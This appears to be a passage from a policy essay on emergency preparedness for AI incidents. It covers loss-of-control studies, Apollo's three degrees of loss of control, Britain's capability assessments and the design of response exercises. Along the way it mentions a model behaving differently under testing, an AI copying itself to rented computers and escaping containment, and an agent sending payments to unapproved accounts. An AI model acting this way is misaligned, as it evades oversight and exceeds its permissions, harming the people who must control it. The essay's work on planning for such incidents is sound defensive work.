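Planners who concentrate on one class of incident can go into much more detail. In a 2025 RAND study of loss of control, Somani and colleagues examine detection, escalation and containment. They found no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Governments depend mostly on developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently during testing. Companies' safety frameworks also lacked a clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

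Their recommendations include a shared definition, clear escalation protocols, regular exercises, whistleblower protection, and fast, flexible containment measures. Most of these would help in other AI incidents too. A protected reporting channel for employees is just as useful if a company is hiding stolen model weights or an unsafe biological model. Technical containment needs more scenario-specific work, because ordinary firewalls and malware detection may not stop an AI that has already gained control of significant resources.

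*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, partly addresses the lack of thresholds by dividing loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but falls below the level of economic damage that US agencies use to define a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

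The Hugging Face breach would probably count as a deviation, judging by the harm it caused. But neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at the time whose agents were involved. Responders who waited to establish the degree could lose the time they needed for containment. They would do better to treat the degree as provisional and act on the worst degree they couldn't yet rule out.

Planning for loss of control could also be a good way to build general capacity. If the pilot's result is correct and the worst of these scenarios require almost everything on its list, a government that prepared for them would have most of what it needed for other AI crises. It could still lack something important, such as a vaccine stockpile, which neither RAND's recommendations nor Apollo's three degrees would provide.

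### Britain's National Capabilities Assessment

Britain already checks its response capabilities across the whole of government. In its National Capabilities Assessment, officials compare the country's preparedness with the demands of the reasonable worst-case scenarios in its risk assessment. The Cabinet Office reports that the 2026 round covered 23 response capabilities and that a dedicated red team challenged the results for the first time. The assessment is internal, and the Cabinet Office wrote that it was addressing "systemic findings" without describing them, so outsiders can't judge how well prepared the country is.

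Officials have also been assessing local capabilities since September 2024. They started with evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local coordination, then covered subjects such as cyberattacks, floods and excess deaths. The assessments have helped departments find gaps between national and local plans. New Orleans had such a gap in 2005, when the city had reserved buses but had too few qualified drivers, and neither the state nor the federal government supplied them.

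In its July 2026 report, the Cabinet Office discussed AI mainly under longer-term challenges, alongside deepfakes and the effect of technology on jobs and social trust. Mengesha and colleagues object that Britain treats AI as a chronic risk, which builds up slowly, rather than as a possible cause of an emergency. They consider the National Capabilities Assessment the only existing British route to preparing for a sudden AI crisis, but found no organisation responsible for working out which capabilities such a crisis would require.

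The assessment can't easily fill this gap by itself, because it depends on the scenarios officials give it. The national register includes a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, so officials can test if hospitals could keep working during one, whether or not the attacker used AI. But if no scenario involves a model that copies itself to rented computers, nobody has to show that Britain could find those computers and switch them off. The UK Government assigns a lead department to each risk in its national assessment, so a risk missing from the assessment may have no department to plan for it.

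Officials are reviewing the risk assessment's method and considering several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027. They could add a few AI scenarios at the same time, even without agreeing on how likely these are. The UK Government also bases its plans for particular catastrophes on a general crisis framework, which it calls "risk agnostic". A plan for an AI emergency could therefore be fairly short, covering mainly the legal powers and technical staff that the framework lacks.

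### What exercises add

An exercise can expose shortages that a written assessment misses, as Exercise Cygnus did in Britain. It also introduces participants to one another. Wayne Fairley of FEMA told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the workshops for the Hurricane Pam exercise had taught participants useful things about other agencies' capabilities, even though the plan was unfinished. Such introductions may be especially valuable for AI, because a government official might otherwise first meet a developer's security team during an emergency.

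Participants have to find the scenario believable. Fontenot's team had local officials check Pam's damage estimates beforehand, fearing that people would otherwise spend the exercise disputing them. AI exercises could easily have the same problem. Someone who thinks a model could never copy itself will want to argue about that instead of deciding whom to call. Starting with a real incident, such as the Hugging Face breach, and then making it worse would avoid some of these arguments.

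AI developers have started to hold exercises too. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its teams work through different scenarios, but its statement is too brief to judge the exercises by. Their value depends on which decisions people practise and whether anyone fixes the problems they find. The exercises Anthropic promised in its safety policy all involve decisions that a company could also face in other incidents, such as who may stop a model.

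Governments are often slow to follow up on exercises. Early findings from Pegasus, Britain's recent pandemic exercise, informed a strategy that the government published in March 2026, but the Cabinet Office doesn't plan to deliver the full report until this winter, at least eight months later. Hallett had recommended publishing findings within three months. The delay matters because participants change jobs and forget what went wrong, and ministers can more easily postpone spending on a problem that nobody has described in public.

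### Does rehearsing one scenario help with another?

There is some reason to think that preparing for one kind of disaster helps with others. In GAO's interviews, 37 of 54 emergency departments said that responding to terrorism was very similar to responding to other disasters, or more similar than different. If about 80% of tasks are the same, people who practise those tasks for a bombing should perform them better after an earthquake. Britain's no-deal Brexit planning may also have helped its response to Covid-19.

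But nobody measured the effect in any of these cases. An overlap in tasks doesn't show that people transfer what they learned, and Katrina was too similar to the rehearsed storm to test whether they do. GAO noted that it was hard to assess what the grants had achieved without comparable standards for responders' performance. The Cabinet Office reports that its crisis-management programme has trained more than 4,500 civil servants since 2023, but attendance doesn't show how much better they now handle a crisis.

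The value of an exercise depends heavily on whether the training helps in other scenarios. Suppose rehearsing a scenario prevents 10% of the loss if that scenario happens. If the scenario accounts for a tenth of all expected loss (r = 0.1) and the training is useless elsewhere, the exercise prevents 1% of the total. If the training also prevents 5% of the loss in every other scenario, the exercise prevents 5.5% of the total, mostly in incidents that nobody rehearsed. If r is 0.6, the figures are 6% and 8%, so the exercise is worth holding even if the training doesn't help elsewhere.

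AI developers could measure this fairly directly. They could have half of their response teams rehearse the theft of model weights, then surprise all the teams with a different drill, such as an agent sending payments to unapproved accounts, and record how many minutes each team takes to revoke the agent's access. If times typically varied by 30 minutes around the average, 20 teams per group would be enough to reliably detect an improvement of about 27 minutes. Detecting a 10-minute improvement would take about 140 teams per group, so several companies would probably have to run the same drill and pool their results.
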